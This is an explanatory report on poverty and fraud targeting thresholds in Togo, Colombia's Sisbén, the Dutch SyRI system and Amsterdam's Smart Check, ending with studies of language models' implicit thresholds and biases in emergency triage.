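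Togo is in that middle range, since a correlation of 0.41 means that the phone model explained about 17% of the variation. The bell-curve formula predicts that paying 29% of people would reach 47% of the poorest, which is what Aiken and colleagues found. Raising the share of variation explained to 27% would increase that to about 52%, while paying 39% of people with the same model would increase it to about 59%. For Novissi's 154,238 registrants, the extra payments would have cost about $1.1 million. Nobody has reported what improving the model would cost, so it is unclear which option is better value.

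Surveys are a third use for the money. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) simulates a programme in Ethiopia that pays $100 per household and has poverty data only for households it has surveyed, at $13 each. It starts from a typical programme, with data on 20% of households and payments for 5%. If the aim is to reach as many people below the poverty line as possible, that programme already has the right balance, and surveys and payments should grow together. Under the welfare formula that the Togo study used, which gives extra weight to the poorest, the programme should shift money from payments to surveys, because telling the very poor from the merely poor is then worth more.

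A government may not need to survey everywhere. Pettersson and colleagues propose a method that uses the satellite model only where its estimates are fairly certain. The government first decides what share of poor neighbourhoods it is willing to miss, say 5%. The method then rules out neighbourhoods that are almost certainly above the poverty line, pays those clearly below it, and sends surveyors to the rest. In simulations for 17 African countries, it delivered more aid per eligible recipient than either surveying every neighbourhood or paying them all. In a related test with a fixed poverty line, relying on the model's single best estimate would have wrongly excluded 20% of poor neighbourhoods. When the researchers capped the rates of wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion at 5% each, the model classified 69% of neighbourhoods and left 31% undecided.

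Better use of the same predictions can also help. Yamin (2026), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, considers programmes that pay more to people who seem poorer. Some people's estimates are very low only because of error, so programmes that don't allow for error spend too much on a few large payments. In simulations for nine African countries, programmes that allowed for it reached about 1.8 times as many poor people with the same budget. Novissi would have gained less from this because its payments hardly varied.

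Under Pettersson and colleagues' method, the family in the 101st canton would probably have had a visit from a surveyor instead of an automatic refusal. Home visits were hard to arrange in 2020, but the researchers had done thousands of interviews by phone and could have made some of those calls to villages on both sides of the border. The cap on missed neighbourhoods holds only on average, so a government could meet a 5% limit for the country while missing far more in one region. It would need to check each region separately.

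## Colombia's poverty score and its separate thresholds for city, town and countryside

Unlike Togo, which had no list of poor households in 2020, Colombia has scored its households since 1995. Most of its social programmes choose recipients with Sisbén, the System for Identifying Potential Beneficiaries of Social Programmes. An official visits a household and asks about its home, health, schooling and work, and the National Planning Department turns the answers into a score. In the first three versions, the score ran from 0 for the poorest to 100, and a household qualified for a programme by scoring below a threshold. CONPES, a council of the president and ministers that approves national policy, reported in *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016) that by September 2016 the register held 35.8 million people and 20 national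 programmes used score thresholds.

### How survey answers become a score

Flórez, Espinosa and Sánchez (2008) describe in *Diseño del Índice Sisbén en su tercera versión* how they designed the third version of Sisbén, Colombia's poverty score, which was used from 2011 to 2021. It covers housing, education, health and vulnerability, with questions about floor material, water supply, unfinished schooling and disability, among others. It leaves out income because the designers, following the economist Amartya Sen, wanted to measure what people are able to do and be, which income shows only in part.

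The calculation has three steps.

1. Each answer gets a degree of deprivation between 0 and 1, which depends on how common that answer and worse ones were in the 2005 census.
2. A weighted sum of these degrees gives a raw score. Uncommon deprivations can carry heavy weights, and the weights differ by zone. Housing accounts for 30% of the score in the main cities, 33% in other towns and 24% in the countryside.
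3. Because raw scores bunched near the top of the scale, the designers stretched them. They took the exponential of the square root of each raw score and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100.

The last step keeps households in the same order but changes the distances between them. A rise from 50 to 60 in the raw score adds about 5 points to the published score, while a rise from 80 to 90 adds about 26. A five-point gap between two households' published scores can therefore reflect a large or a very small difference in living conditions.

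### From one zone to 64

The table follows the official history given by CONPES and by Pabón (2022), in *Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios de Programas Sociales*.

| Version | In use from | Zones | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1995 | One national zone | Income |
| Second | 2005 | Urban, rural | Living conditions |
| Third | 2011 | 14 main cities, other urban, rural | Living conditions |
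| Fourth | 2021 | 64: town and countryside in each department, with a separate model for Bogotá | Income and living conditions |

The history of the first version is disputed. Flórez and colleagues write that it already had separate urban and rural levels.

The second version gave rural households a reason to ask officials to count them as living in a village. Its urban formula was more demanding, so it made the same household look poorer. CONPES's *Actualización de los criterios para la determinación, identificación y selección de beneficiarios* (2008) reports that rural households often asked for this change. The change did not always help them, because the urban thresholds were lower too. The second-poorest level ended at 22 points in towns and villages but at 32 in the countryside, so a farm household with 33 points would have had to lose 11 through the change to qualify at that level.

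The boundary was also hard to defend. A village generally needed at least 20 adjoining homes to count as a populated centre, so one new house could change the formula for the other 19. Local governments complained about this definition, and in 2008 CONPES gave their complaints and the manipulation as its two reasons for redrawing the zones. The third version still kept the boundary, putting populated centres in the "other urban" zone and scattered farms in the rural one.

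The move to 64 zones had more to do with poverty. Households in Bogotá and Pasto, a city in the south-west, got the same score if they gave the same answers, though 11% of people were income-poor in Bogotá and 34% in Pasto. CONPES treated this as a fault, but the difference in poverty rates does not prove that it was one, because a well-paid family in Pasto is not poor just because its neighbours are. The score is at fault only if households that give the same answers have lower incomes in Pasto than in Bogotá, which a separate local model can estimate.

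### The same score in Bogotá and on a farm

Under the third version of Sisbén, each programme set its own threshold for each zone. Ser Pilo Paga, a scholarship programme launched in October 2014, paid tuition at selective universities for poor students with high exam marks. *Targeting Social Assistance*, by Londoño-Vélez, Rodríguez and colleagues, gives the programme's three Sisbén thresholds. Red Unidos, a support programme for families in extreme poverty, had a very different set, published in ANSPE's *Resolución número 375 de 2012*.

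| Zone | Ser Pilo Paga | Red Unidos |
|---|---|---|
| 14 main cities | 57.21 | 23.40 |
| Other urban | 56.32 | 32.20 |
| Rural | 40.75 | 26.12 |

A student in Bogotá with an excellent exam mark and a household score of 50 qualifies for the scholarship, but a student on a remote farm with the same mark and score does not. However, a farm family with a score of 25 can join Red Unidos, while a Bogotá family with the same score can't.

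Each zone had its own formula, so a score of 50 in the countryside represents different living conditions from a score of 50 in Bogotá. These thresholds therefore don't show which zone a programme favoured. To find out whether Ser Pilo Paga was stricter with rural students, someone would have to compare the incomes or living conditions of households just below each threshold. Londoño-Vélez and colleagues do not make that comparison or explain why the rural threshold was so much lower.

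The zones could also treat similar households differently on either side of a city's boundary. Farmland belonging to the 14 main cities counted as "other urban". If two farming households on opposite sides of Pasto's municipal boundary gave identical answers, the planning department would score the one inside with the town formula and the scholarship programme would apply a threshold of 56.32. The one outside would get the rural formula and a threshold of 40.75.

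### Scores just below the threshold

A fixed threshold rewards a household for scoring slightly lower, if somebody knows how to lower the score. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), the economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that scores in the first version of Colombia's poverty score began to bunch just below the eligibility threshold once local officials knew the formula. Real changes in poverty would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The bunching was sharper where elections for mayor were more competitive, which suggests that, besides households exaggerating their need, politicians were using eligibility to win support.

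Later versions had similar problems. Under the second version, 30% of requests to revise a score concerned the neighbourhood class that appears on a household's electricity bill. According to CONPES, tax records also showed that 63,000 people in the register filed income-tax returns. The third version dropped the neighbourhood class, and its designers tried to spread the weight so that no single answer would decide the result, but eight variables still came to account for half of the score.

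One type of dwelling made up no more than 7% of homes in national surveys, but 24% of registered homes in the main cities, 32% in other towns and 43% in the countryside. The register left out many better-off people, but it covered about three-quarters of the population, so the share should have been only about 10% even if every household in such a dwelling was registered. Most of the excess must come from false answers or bad records.

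CONPES also describes individual families, but these cases are weaker evidence. One family said it had moved from a house to a single room, and its score fell from 12 to 5.1. Another reported less schooling and more members, and its score fell from 13.7 to 1.9. Both had already scored low enough for Red Unidos in any zone, so they had little to gain by lying. They may have lied without knowing where the thresholds were, or their circumstances may really have changed.

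### Whether to keep the formula secret

The government tried to keep the details of the third version secret. A chart of its weights in the 2016 policy document labels the variables only "Health 1", "Education 2" and so on. But municipal offices could calculate a provisional score before the official one, so staff and applicants could see which answers lowered it. The details therefore stayed hidden mainly from people who had no contacts in the local office. For the fourth version, CONPES planned to create a single national database and end local calculations.

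Secrecy makes both cheating and finding mistakes harder. For *Colombia Case Study*, a 2025 study by the American Institutes for Research and the Universidad de los Andes, García, Galeano and León interviewed a woman in Soacha, near Bogotá. Her household had moved from A1, the poorest group in the fourth version of the score, to C7. She lost her payments from Familias en Acción, a cash programme for poor families with children, and said nobody had warned her. She thought her technical education was the reason. A mother in Bogotá had heard from colleagues that even a free training course raises the score.

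They may be right, because the fourth version gives much more weight to a household's capacity to earn. If people believe that a certificate will cost them their benefits, some will hide it and others may not study for it. The planning department could tell each household which of its own answers had changed its group, without publishing the weights. After enough of these explanations people could work out much of the formula, so this would be safe only if officials could check the important answers. Such checks had begun to work by September 2016, when monthly comparisons with other records had flagged 150,635 dead people on the register. (Whether the law entitles the woman in Soacha to an explanation is a separate matter.)

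### What happened when a scholarship used the score

Ser Pilo Paga gave families a large new reason to want a low Sisbén score. The share of national exam takers with a score rose from 59% in 2012 to 67% in 2015, and the share below the programme's thresholds also grew. Londoño-Vélez and colleagues list both increases among the responses to the programme.

Their own yearly figures make that doubtful. The share of students with a score who were below the thresholds rose from 77% in 2012 to 82% in 2014, and nearly all of that rise came before the October announcement. It then took four more years to reach 88%. Registration was also growing at about the same pace before the scholarship existed. Some families probably sought a lower score, but the totals don't show it.

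The response is much clearer in exam results. The number of students below the poverty thresholds who scored at least 318 rose from about 10,000 in 2014 to nearly 16,200 in 2015. By 2017, the number scoring at least 348 was 2.3 times the number predicted from the 2014 results. A threshold that people can meet by studying can thus encourage real effort, while a poverty threshold mainly rewards being or appearing poor.

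Because the budget could not cover all of these students, the government raised the exam threshold from 310 in 2014 to 348 in 2017 and left the three Sisbén thresholds unchanged. In 2017, 24,159 students were below the poverty thresholds and in the top tenth of the exam, but only 7,600 met the new exam threshold. The government could have lowered the Sisbén thresholds instead, which would have kept places for the poorest of the high-scoring students. Londoño-Vélez and colleagues report that giving priority to exam marks favours students from better-off backgrounds and does less to raise the number who go to college, though recipients then attend better colleges and may earn more.

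The exam threshold was the same everywhere, which critics said put rural students at a disadvantage because the top marks were concentrated in cities such as Bogotá. Separate poverty thresholds had not been enough to make the scholarship reach the whole country. Under a new name and a new president, the programme guaranteed at least three recipients from each of the 32 departments in 2018, and in 2019 it automatically extended aid to the top ten students from each of the 12 poorest departments. The government of Gustavo Petro, who won the presidency in 2022, abolished the programme and put the money into public universities.

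### One threshold and 64 formulas

The main argument for treating places differently is that the same answer means different things in different places. Piped water separates richer from poorer households in the countryside, but nearly every home in a large city has it. A specialist told García and colleagues that a city family may have water, a school and a clinic nearby and still have almost no income. Rent and food can also cost more in a city, so the same income buys less there. One national formula with one threshold would tend to miss such city families.

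The fourth version builds these differences into the score. A statistical model estimates a household's income from its answers, weighting each answer by department and by whether the household lives in town or countryside. CONPES originally planned to rank the people in each zone and divide them into 100 equal groups. Programmes would then have decided how many groups to admit in each zone. A programme that admitted the poorest 20 groups in every zone would have included people who were not poor in a zone with 11% poverty and excluded many poor people in a zone with 34%.

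The version that took effect in 2021 instead sorts households by estimated poverty into groups A (extreme poverty), B (poverty), C (vulnerable) and D (the rest). Pabón points out that programmes now need one threshold instead of three. Familias en Acción set its threshold at B4 for the whole country. This is better in principle, because B4 is meant to describe the same degree of poverty in Bogotá and on a farm, and a programme that wants to favour either place has to do so openly.

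Two families with the same answers on either side of a departmental boundary may still land in different groups because their departments have different weights. Anyone could look up the old scholarship thresholds of 57.21 in Bogotá and 40.75 on a farm, but almost nobody can see how 64 sets of weights affect a particular family. More zones also mean fewer surveyed households in each, so the planning department had to combine two years of the national statistics office's labour and income survey to estimate the models.

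People who move need a new survey, and their new zone has a different formula. According to García and colleagues, a household must have had a fixed address for at least six months to get a classification. This rule excludes many people whom poverty or violence has recently forced to move. The third version excluded street dwellers altogether, since its survey began with the home.

Old data may have done more harm than badly drawn zones. In 2016, 74% of people on the register had information dating from 2009–2011, partly because they feared losing benefits if they reported an improvement. CONPES also simulated the third version of the score on fresh survey answers. The share of income-poor people scoring above 50, which is too high for many programmes, rose from 19.8% in 2011 to 28.5% in 2015, although the zones had not changed. The score did not measure income and its weights still came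 from the 2005 census. Adding more zones would not have fixed either problem.

### Poor families who received nothing

García and colleagues used a 2023 household survey to estimate how many poor families Familias en Acción missed in its last year. Among families with children in extreme income poverty, 79% reported no payment from it. When Renta Ciudadana, its successor, and an emergency payment from the pandemic are also counted, 71% reported no payment from any of the three. Some families may have forgotten a payment or known the programme by another name.

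The threshold cannot explain all of this. The researchers had no access to Sisbén scores, so they could not separate families the score had wrongly rejected from families who qualified but never enrolled. Enrolment was probably a large part of the problem. Familias en Acción held an enrolment campaign in 2012 and the next one in 2021, so a family that became poor in 2014 could have waited seven years with a qualifying score. Enrolling could also require travelling to a government office and losing a day's pay.

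Familias en Acción reached only 10% of households in the lowest tenth by income, compared with 18% in the next tenth. Migrants fared worst, heading fewer than 1% of the poor families that received the benefit but 8% to 14% of the poor families that received nothing. Many migrants, mostly from Venezuela, lacked the identity documents that both the survey and the programme required.

Most of the poor families that the programme missed lived in urban areas. Among income-poor families with children, half of the recipients lived in rural areas, but only 32.5% of the non-recipients did. These figures imply that the programme reached about 28% of poor rural families and 16% of poor urban ones. The rural average hides large gaps in access that the interviews found in remote places.

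García and colleagues recommend that Colombia go back to giving priority to the poorest municipalities and consider paying everyone in places where nearly everyone is poor. A score used there excludes few people who could do without the money, and each mistake leaves out a family in need. Universal payments would spare those families the survey and the wait, but eligibility would change sharply at the municipal border, as it did between Togo's cantons. García and colleagues also recommend relaxing the document rules for migrants and covering the cost of enrolling, which would help poor families on both sides of such a border.

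### The new income registry

Colombia is preparing to replace Sisbén with a Universal Income Registry, which will combine what households report with other official records. According to El Cronista's *Reclasificación del Sisbén*, the planning department has been updating classifications since January 2026, and the registry will replace the current model gradually. The government plans three phases so that benefits continue during the change. Some households will move between groups A and D, in either direction, so they may gain or lose benefits.

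The registry should make false answers easier to catch and old ones easier to correct. It is also meant to estimate the earning capacity of individuals, which could help in cases like one that a woman in Quibdó described to García and colleagues. Her sister, who had no job and could no longer pay rent, moved into a room in her house. Sisbén then counted the two as one household, and the sister could not get the programme.

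However, official records contain little information about people who work informally, as about 60% of Colombians do, according to a consultant García and colleagues interviewed. A street trader or farm labourer may lose half her income without any change in a government database. For these workers, the registry will still have to rely on what they report and on a model's estimate, so its errors are likely to be largest where informal work is most common.

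## Dutch welfare-fraud detection in poor neighbourhoods

In 2013 the Netherlands passed a law for combining official records to decide whom to investigate for fraud, whereas Colombia's new registry will combine such records to decide which households get help. The Dutch system was called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or risk indication system), and the government used it only in so-called problem districts. People who crossed its threshold became candidates for investigation.

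The Hague District Court ended SyRI with its 2020 judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. According to the judgment, a project began when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to apply the system.

1. The bodies handed over their files. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, debts, housing and education, and the court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible".
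2. A processing agency replaced names with codes, linked the files and ran them through a risk model. Each risk indicator that a person matched added points to a score. Anyone below a preset threshold dropped out.
3. The agency restored the names of the rest and passed them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who chose the cases worth investigating.
4. The minister sent the participating bodies a risk report on each of those people and could keep it in a register for two years. Nobody had to tell the person.

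The state told the court that rarer indicators earned more points. Lawmakers had given the example of someone who has several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers several vehicles in a short time. But a rare indicator is evidence of fraud only if fraudsters match it more often than honest people do. If 1% of each group match it, it does not help an investigator tell them apart. The state said that the inspectorate had verified its indicators in practice, but did not show the court how.

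Between 2008 and 2014, 22 anti-fraud projects used SyRI or a precursor, and 19 of the 21 completed projects searched particular neighbourhoods. Five more projects followed from 2015, including ones in Rotterdam, Haarlem and the "vulnerable neighbourhoods" of Capelle aan den IJssel. Nobody outside the chosen areas had a score, so no combination of garages and vehicles there could trigger a SyRI report. As with the canton border in Togo, where people lived determined whether the system applied to them, but in the Dutch case being included was a burden rather than a benefit.

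### Thresholds for help and for suspicion

A clinic's failure to identify a sick patient harms that patient, whereas a missed fraud case costs public money. In fraud detection, the harm to individuals comes from needless investigations. Dutch investigators can demand bank records, summon people to meetings and visit their homes, and payments may be late during the investigation. A benefit recipient in Denmark told Amnesty International that being investigated was like "sitting at the end of the gun", according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

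The threshold formula, C/(B + C), still applies, with B as the value of finding a case of fraud and C as the harm of a needless investigation. If B is nine times C, the threshold is 10%. If a needless investigation does twice as much harm to a poor claimant, because she has no savings to live on while she waits, the threshold for investigating her rises to 2C/(B + 2C), or about 18%. Extra concern for the worse-off therefore raises the threshold for investigating them, although it lowers the threshold for helping them.

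Anyone who wants to search poor districts harder therefore needs a different argument. One is that fraud is more common there, which random checks could test. Another is that early checks protect claimants, since people who receive money by mistake may have to repay it and fall into debt. Amsterdam later used this argument for its own system. It is reasonable for new applications, when nobody has spent the money yet, but it doesn't justify checking only the poorest streets.

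Using address as a proxy here puts honest residents under scrutiny because of where they live, and they can escape it only by moving. When address is used to allocate help, the harm is instead that some well-off residents get help they don't need.

### The state's defence of targeting

The state argued that fraud was large enough to justify SyRI. It cited €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud, and said that fraud weakens the solidarity on which the benefits system depends. These sums show that fraud matters, but because they are national totals, they can't show that it is concentrated in the districts SyRI searched.

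The minister had said that the neighbourhood projects in particular were meant to improve living conditions. The teams also offered care and support to people who tend to avoid it. That is a benefit, but combining it with a fraud investigation is awkward, because people who avoid official help are unlikely to trust it when an inspector is part of the visit.

The state also denied that SyRI predicted anyone's behaviour. It said the system used a simple decision tree to compare existing facts and look for discrepancies, such as two people who claim benefits from different addresses but live together. An official then had to examine the discrepancy before anyone took a decision with legal consequences. The state defended the secrecy of the model by saying that people would adjust their conduct if they knew the indicators. The government had already told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament,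 that a fraud algorithm could lose its value if published.

Another defence of checking poor districts more is that they have more claimants. If one district has 2,000 benefit recipients and another has 500, making four times as many checks in the first treats recipients in both alike. This could justify many more checks in poor districts, but not SyRI's pattern of checking some districts and leaving others out entirely.

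### What the court decided and left open

A coalition of civil-society groups led by the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists brought the case, and a trade union federation joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

The court agreed that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing social need, and it did not consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves. But it ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect because the law had too few safeguards for so large an intrusion. The state had not disclosed the indicators or the risk model, so the court could not verify even the state's claim that SyRI used a simple decision tree. Residents could hardly contest a risk report without knowing that it existed or what had produced it. Each public body judged for itself whether its own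 files were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined data before a project began.

Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned the court that SyRI threatened human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society", according to the American Society of International Law. The claimants called the system discriminatory and stigmatising. The court saw a real risk that SyRI would make connections based on bias, for instance about low socio-economic status or an immigration background. The court could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk, because the model was secret. But it said that using SyRI only in problem districts "need not imply that such use is disproportionate".

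The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated and did not forbid the government to search poor districts first. It also left open whether a risk report was the kind of automated decision that European data-protection law restricts, and whether SyRI violated the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. It refused to order the state to publish the risk models or destroy the data, and left in place the general rules under which agencies exchange records.

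Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020) interprets the judgment as affirming that people who need support are rights-holders, not suspects. This interpretation goes further than the court's reasoning. A new law with published indicators and independent review might satisfy the judgment and still send investigators to the same neighbourhoods.

### How searching a district harder makes it look worse

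The claimants also argued that searching problem districts confirms their reputation, because investigators find more irregularities where they look more. This can happen even if fraud is equally common everywhere. Suppose 2% of people in each of two districts commit fraud, and the authorities choose whom to check at random.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
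| True cases of fraud | 200 | 200 |
| People checked | 2,000 | 500 |
| Cases found | 40 | 10 |
| Cases found per 1,000 residents | 4 | 1 |
| Cases found per 100 checks | 2 | 2 |

A model trained on the raw counts would rate the first district four times as risky. If the authorities then divided next year's 2,500 checks in proportion to the cases found, the first district would get 2,000 again, and the same false difference would recur every year. If they sent all 2,500 checks to the district that looked riskier, they would find 50 cases there and none in the other, and would have no new data from the other district to correct the mistake.

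The loop can also hide a real difference in the opposite direction. If the true rate in the second district were 3%, the 500 checks there would find 15 cases, still far fewer than the other district's 40. Allocating checks in proportion to cases found would gradually move them to the second district, but that district would not get the larger share until the fifth year.

Counting cases per check solves the problem only if the checks are random. If officials in the second district check only people whom neighbours have reported, they might find fraud in 10% of checks and conclude that the district is the worse one. The Dutch advisory commission opinion *Risk profiling for social welfare re-examination* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues) favours combining profiling with random samples to break such loops. But at a fraud rate of 2%, random checks trouble 49 honest people for each case found,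 though they spread that burden evenly.

SyRI's rules made a feedback loop possible, because agencies had to report the outcome of each risk report to the minister and the inspectorate could adjust the model in response. SyRI ran only in problem districts, so these outcomes contained no information about other places. This would have distorted the model only if its indicators included location or something correlated with it. The state kept the indicators secret, so whether the model was distorted is unknown.

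Dutch police used a different system for more than ten years to predict where and when burglaries and robberies would happen. They stopped at the end of 2025, according to Drimble's *Heeft elk veiligheidsprobleem wel een AI-oplossing nodig?* (2026). The risk of a feedback loop is probably smaller for burglary than for benefit fraud, because victims report burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby, whereas hardly anyone learns of an undeclared bank account until an official looks for it.

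### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out in 2019 to build a fraud model that would avoid such problems. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project from its design to its cancellation. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model, making the project far more open than SyRI had been.

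Smart Check scored every new welfare application in the city, regardless of neighbourhood. It was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which applications to investigate, and to send investigators fewer applications, a larger share of which contained real errors. More than half of the investigations that caseworkers started found no wrongdoing. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

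The model used 15 inputs, among them earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also left out postcodes, because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. An older scoring system in Amsterdam and other cities had counted neighbourhood, education, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

Past investigations still influenced the model even without the postcode as an input. It was trained on 3,400 earlier investigations, so its data covered only people whom caseworkers had already suspected. If caseworkers had judged one group more harshly, the model could reproduce that pattern through the remaining inputs.

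The training data also distorted the threshold score of 0.56. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If the score was calibrated on data in which exactly half the cases deserved investigation, and the true share among new applicants was 7%, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real risk of about 9%. To flag only people with a real risk of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The real data were messier, but the scores clearly overstated the risk.

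### Correcting the bias

The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and staff re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against migrants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
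| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

A critic could use the first three rows to show bias against non-Dutch applicants and the last to show bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants merited investigation, compared with 60% of the others. Unequal base rates produce this sort of conflict, as the example of the two districts showed. The 60% may reflect harsher judgements of non-Dutch applicants, since the city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

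Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would carry the same burden of wrongful investigation. It reweighted the training data, giving less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality whose cases had merited investigation and more weight to those whose cases had not. It did the reverse for applicants with a Western nationality.

Reweighting changed how strongly features common among non-Western applicants affected the score, including when Dutch applicants had them. The model still did not use nationality as an input, so two applicants with identical inputs got identical scores. Reweighting therefore differs from giving each nationality its own threshold.

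Before the correction, applicants with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. On the test data, the correction nearly eliminated that gap, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal averages could still hide unfair treatment of smaller groups, such as migrant women.

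### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee first checked whether a flagged application warranted a full investigation, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit. Before the results were in, the entry stated that the model assessed applications better than staff and treated almost all groups more equally.

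The results were disappointing because the model sent more applications for investigation and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding the ones that deserved it. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold had probably been too low, which the city could have fixed by raising it. It found the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance may have played a part. If the model had wrongly flagged 100 of 800 men and 122 of 800 women, the rate for women would have been 22% higher. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in nine even if the model treated both sexes alike.

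The account on the city's Openresearch.amsterdam project page is more favourable. According to the page, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. An inconclusive bias analysis is plausible with so few applications. The claim that the model did better is harder to believe because, according to Lighthouse Reports, it had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no parallel results to compare it with.

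### The clients' council and the decision to stop

The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project long before the pilot. City staff first presented the plan to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It objected to treating age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control. It also called the use of so much personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

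The argument from rarity has some merit. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, a model that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags only 10% of the others will still be wrong in four out of five flags. The city responded by removing age and several other inputs, but it went ahead with the model against the council's advice. Its data protection officer, a municipal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the plan.

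In November 2023, the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain it could prevent unintended discrimination. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Some of the team had wanted another 12 months to improve it. The city council agreed to stop in April 2024, by which time the project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

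The caseworkers could not meet a standard of certainty either. The city's analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and the decision put them back in charge. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said her group had always maintained this. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but postponed it several times. Groot Wassink could have given a simpler reason for the decision. According to the investigators, the model did not reduce the number of people under investigation, and that reduction was the main benefit it offered applicants.

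In Cursor's 2026 article *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts said that preventing discrimination completely is almost impossible, partly because it can be established only after it has happened. She found it hard to say whether governments should stop using fraud algorithms altogether, and suggested that they might do better to prevent fraud in the first place.

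De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Since July 2025 the city has used a more limited algorithm, which picks out qualifying requests for municipal tax relief and leaves the final decision to an official, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. If officials still check the requests it passes over, a mistake makes a poor household wait longer but does not send an investigator to its home. The tool considers only people who have already applied, so it can't find those who don't.

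## Language models that change triage urgency with a patient's circumstances

Amsterdam could inspect and change its fraud model's 15 inputs and its threshold of 0.56. A large language model that sorts emergency patients has no fixed list of inputs or numerical threshold. It takes a description of the patient in ordinary words and returns an urgency level, usually on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), the five-level scale that most American emergency departments use. Level 1 patients need life-saving treatment at once. Level 2 covers high-risk situations, confusion and severe pain. Levels 3 to 5 depend on how many resources, such as blood tests or a scan, a stable patient will probably need: two or more at level 3, one at level 4 and none at level 5.

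Developers can put these definitions in the prompt, the instructions that accompany each case. But the definitions don't specify how likely a dangerous illness must be for a situation to count as high-risk, so in practice the model applies an implicit threshold that nobody chose.

### Inferring a threshold from answers

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, inferred models' implicit thresholds by asking two separate questions about each case: how likely the patient is to need emergency care, and what the patient should do. They used 1,248 versions of cases written by doctors. A model that recommends emergency care whenever its own estimate exceeds about 17% acts as if a missed emergency were five times as bad as a needless visit, since 1/(1 + 5) is about 17%. The implicit thresholds varied widely between models, and even between reasoning settings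 of the same model.

Yamin and colleagues used the method to explain why ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, had sent only 48% of emergencies to an emergency department in an earlier test. GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, ranked cases by risk very well. When the researchers told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals. They conclude that much of the failure came from the threshold rather than poor diagnosis.

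The 48% figure is fragile, however. The supplement to the earlier test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), by Ramaswamy and colleagues, shows that all 64 emergency cases were variants of two stories, an asthma attack and a diabetic crisis. The service rated the asthma attack too low in 28 of 32 answers and the diabetic crisis too low in 5 of 32. An error specific to the asthma story could therefore be mistaken for a badly set threshold.

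The other method is to run the same case twice with one detail changed. This shows whether the answer depends on that detail, but it doesn't measure the threshold.

### Details that shift urgency whichever way they are worded

Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini on 220 emergency records from a Boston hospital, changing one detail at a time. Zhang chose 32 details that should not affect urgency, such as insurance and neighbourhood income, and wrote a favourable and an unfavourable sentence for each, such as that the patient lived in a well-resourced neighbourhood or in an area with high poverty rates. Zhang put the sentence before the patient's age, sex, race, complaint and vital signs, then compared the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) levels the model gave each record with no added sentence,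 with the favourable sentence and with the unfavourable one.

The two wordings led to significantly different average ESI levels for three-quarters of the details, though a significant difference can still be far smaller than one level. Some details shifted urgency in the same direction whichever way Zhang worded them. Zhang attributes this to the model reacting to certain words rather than to their meaning.

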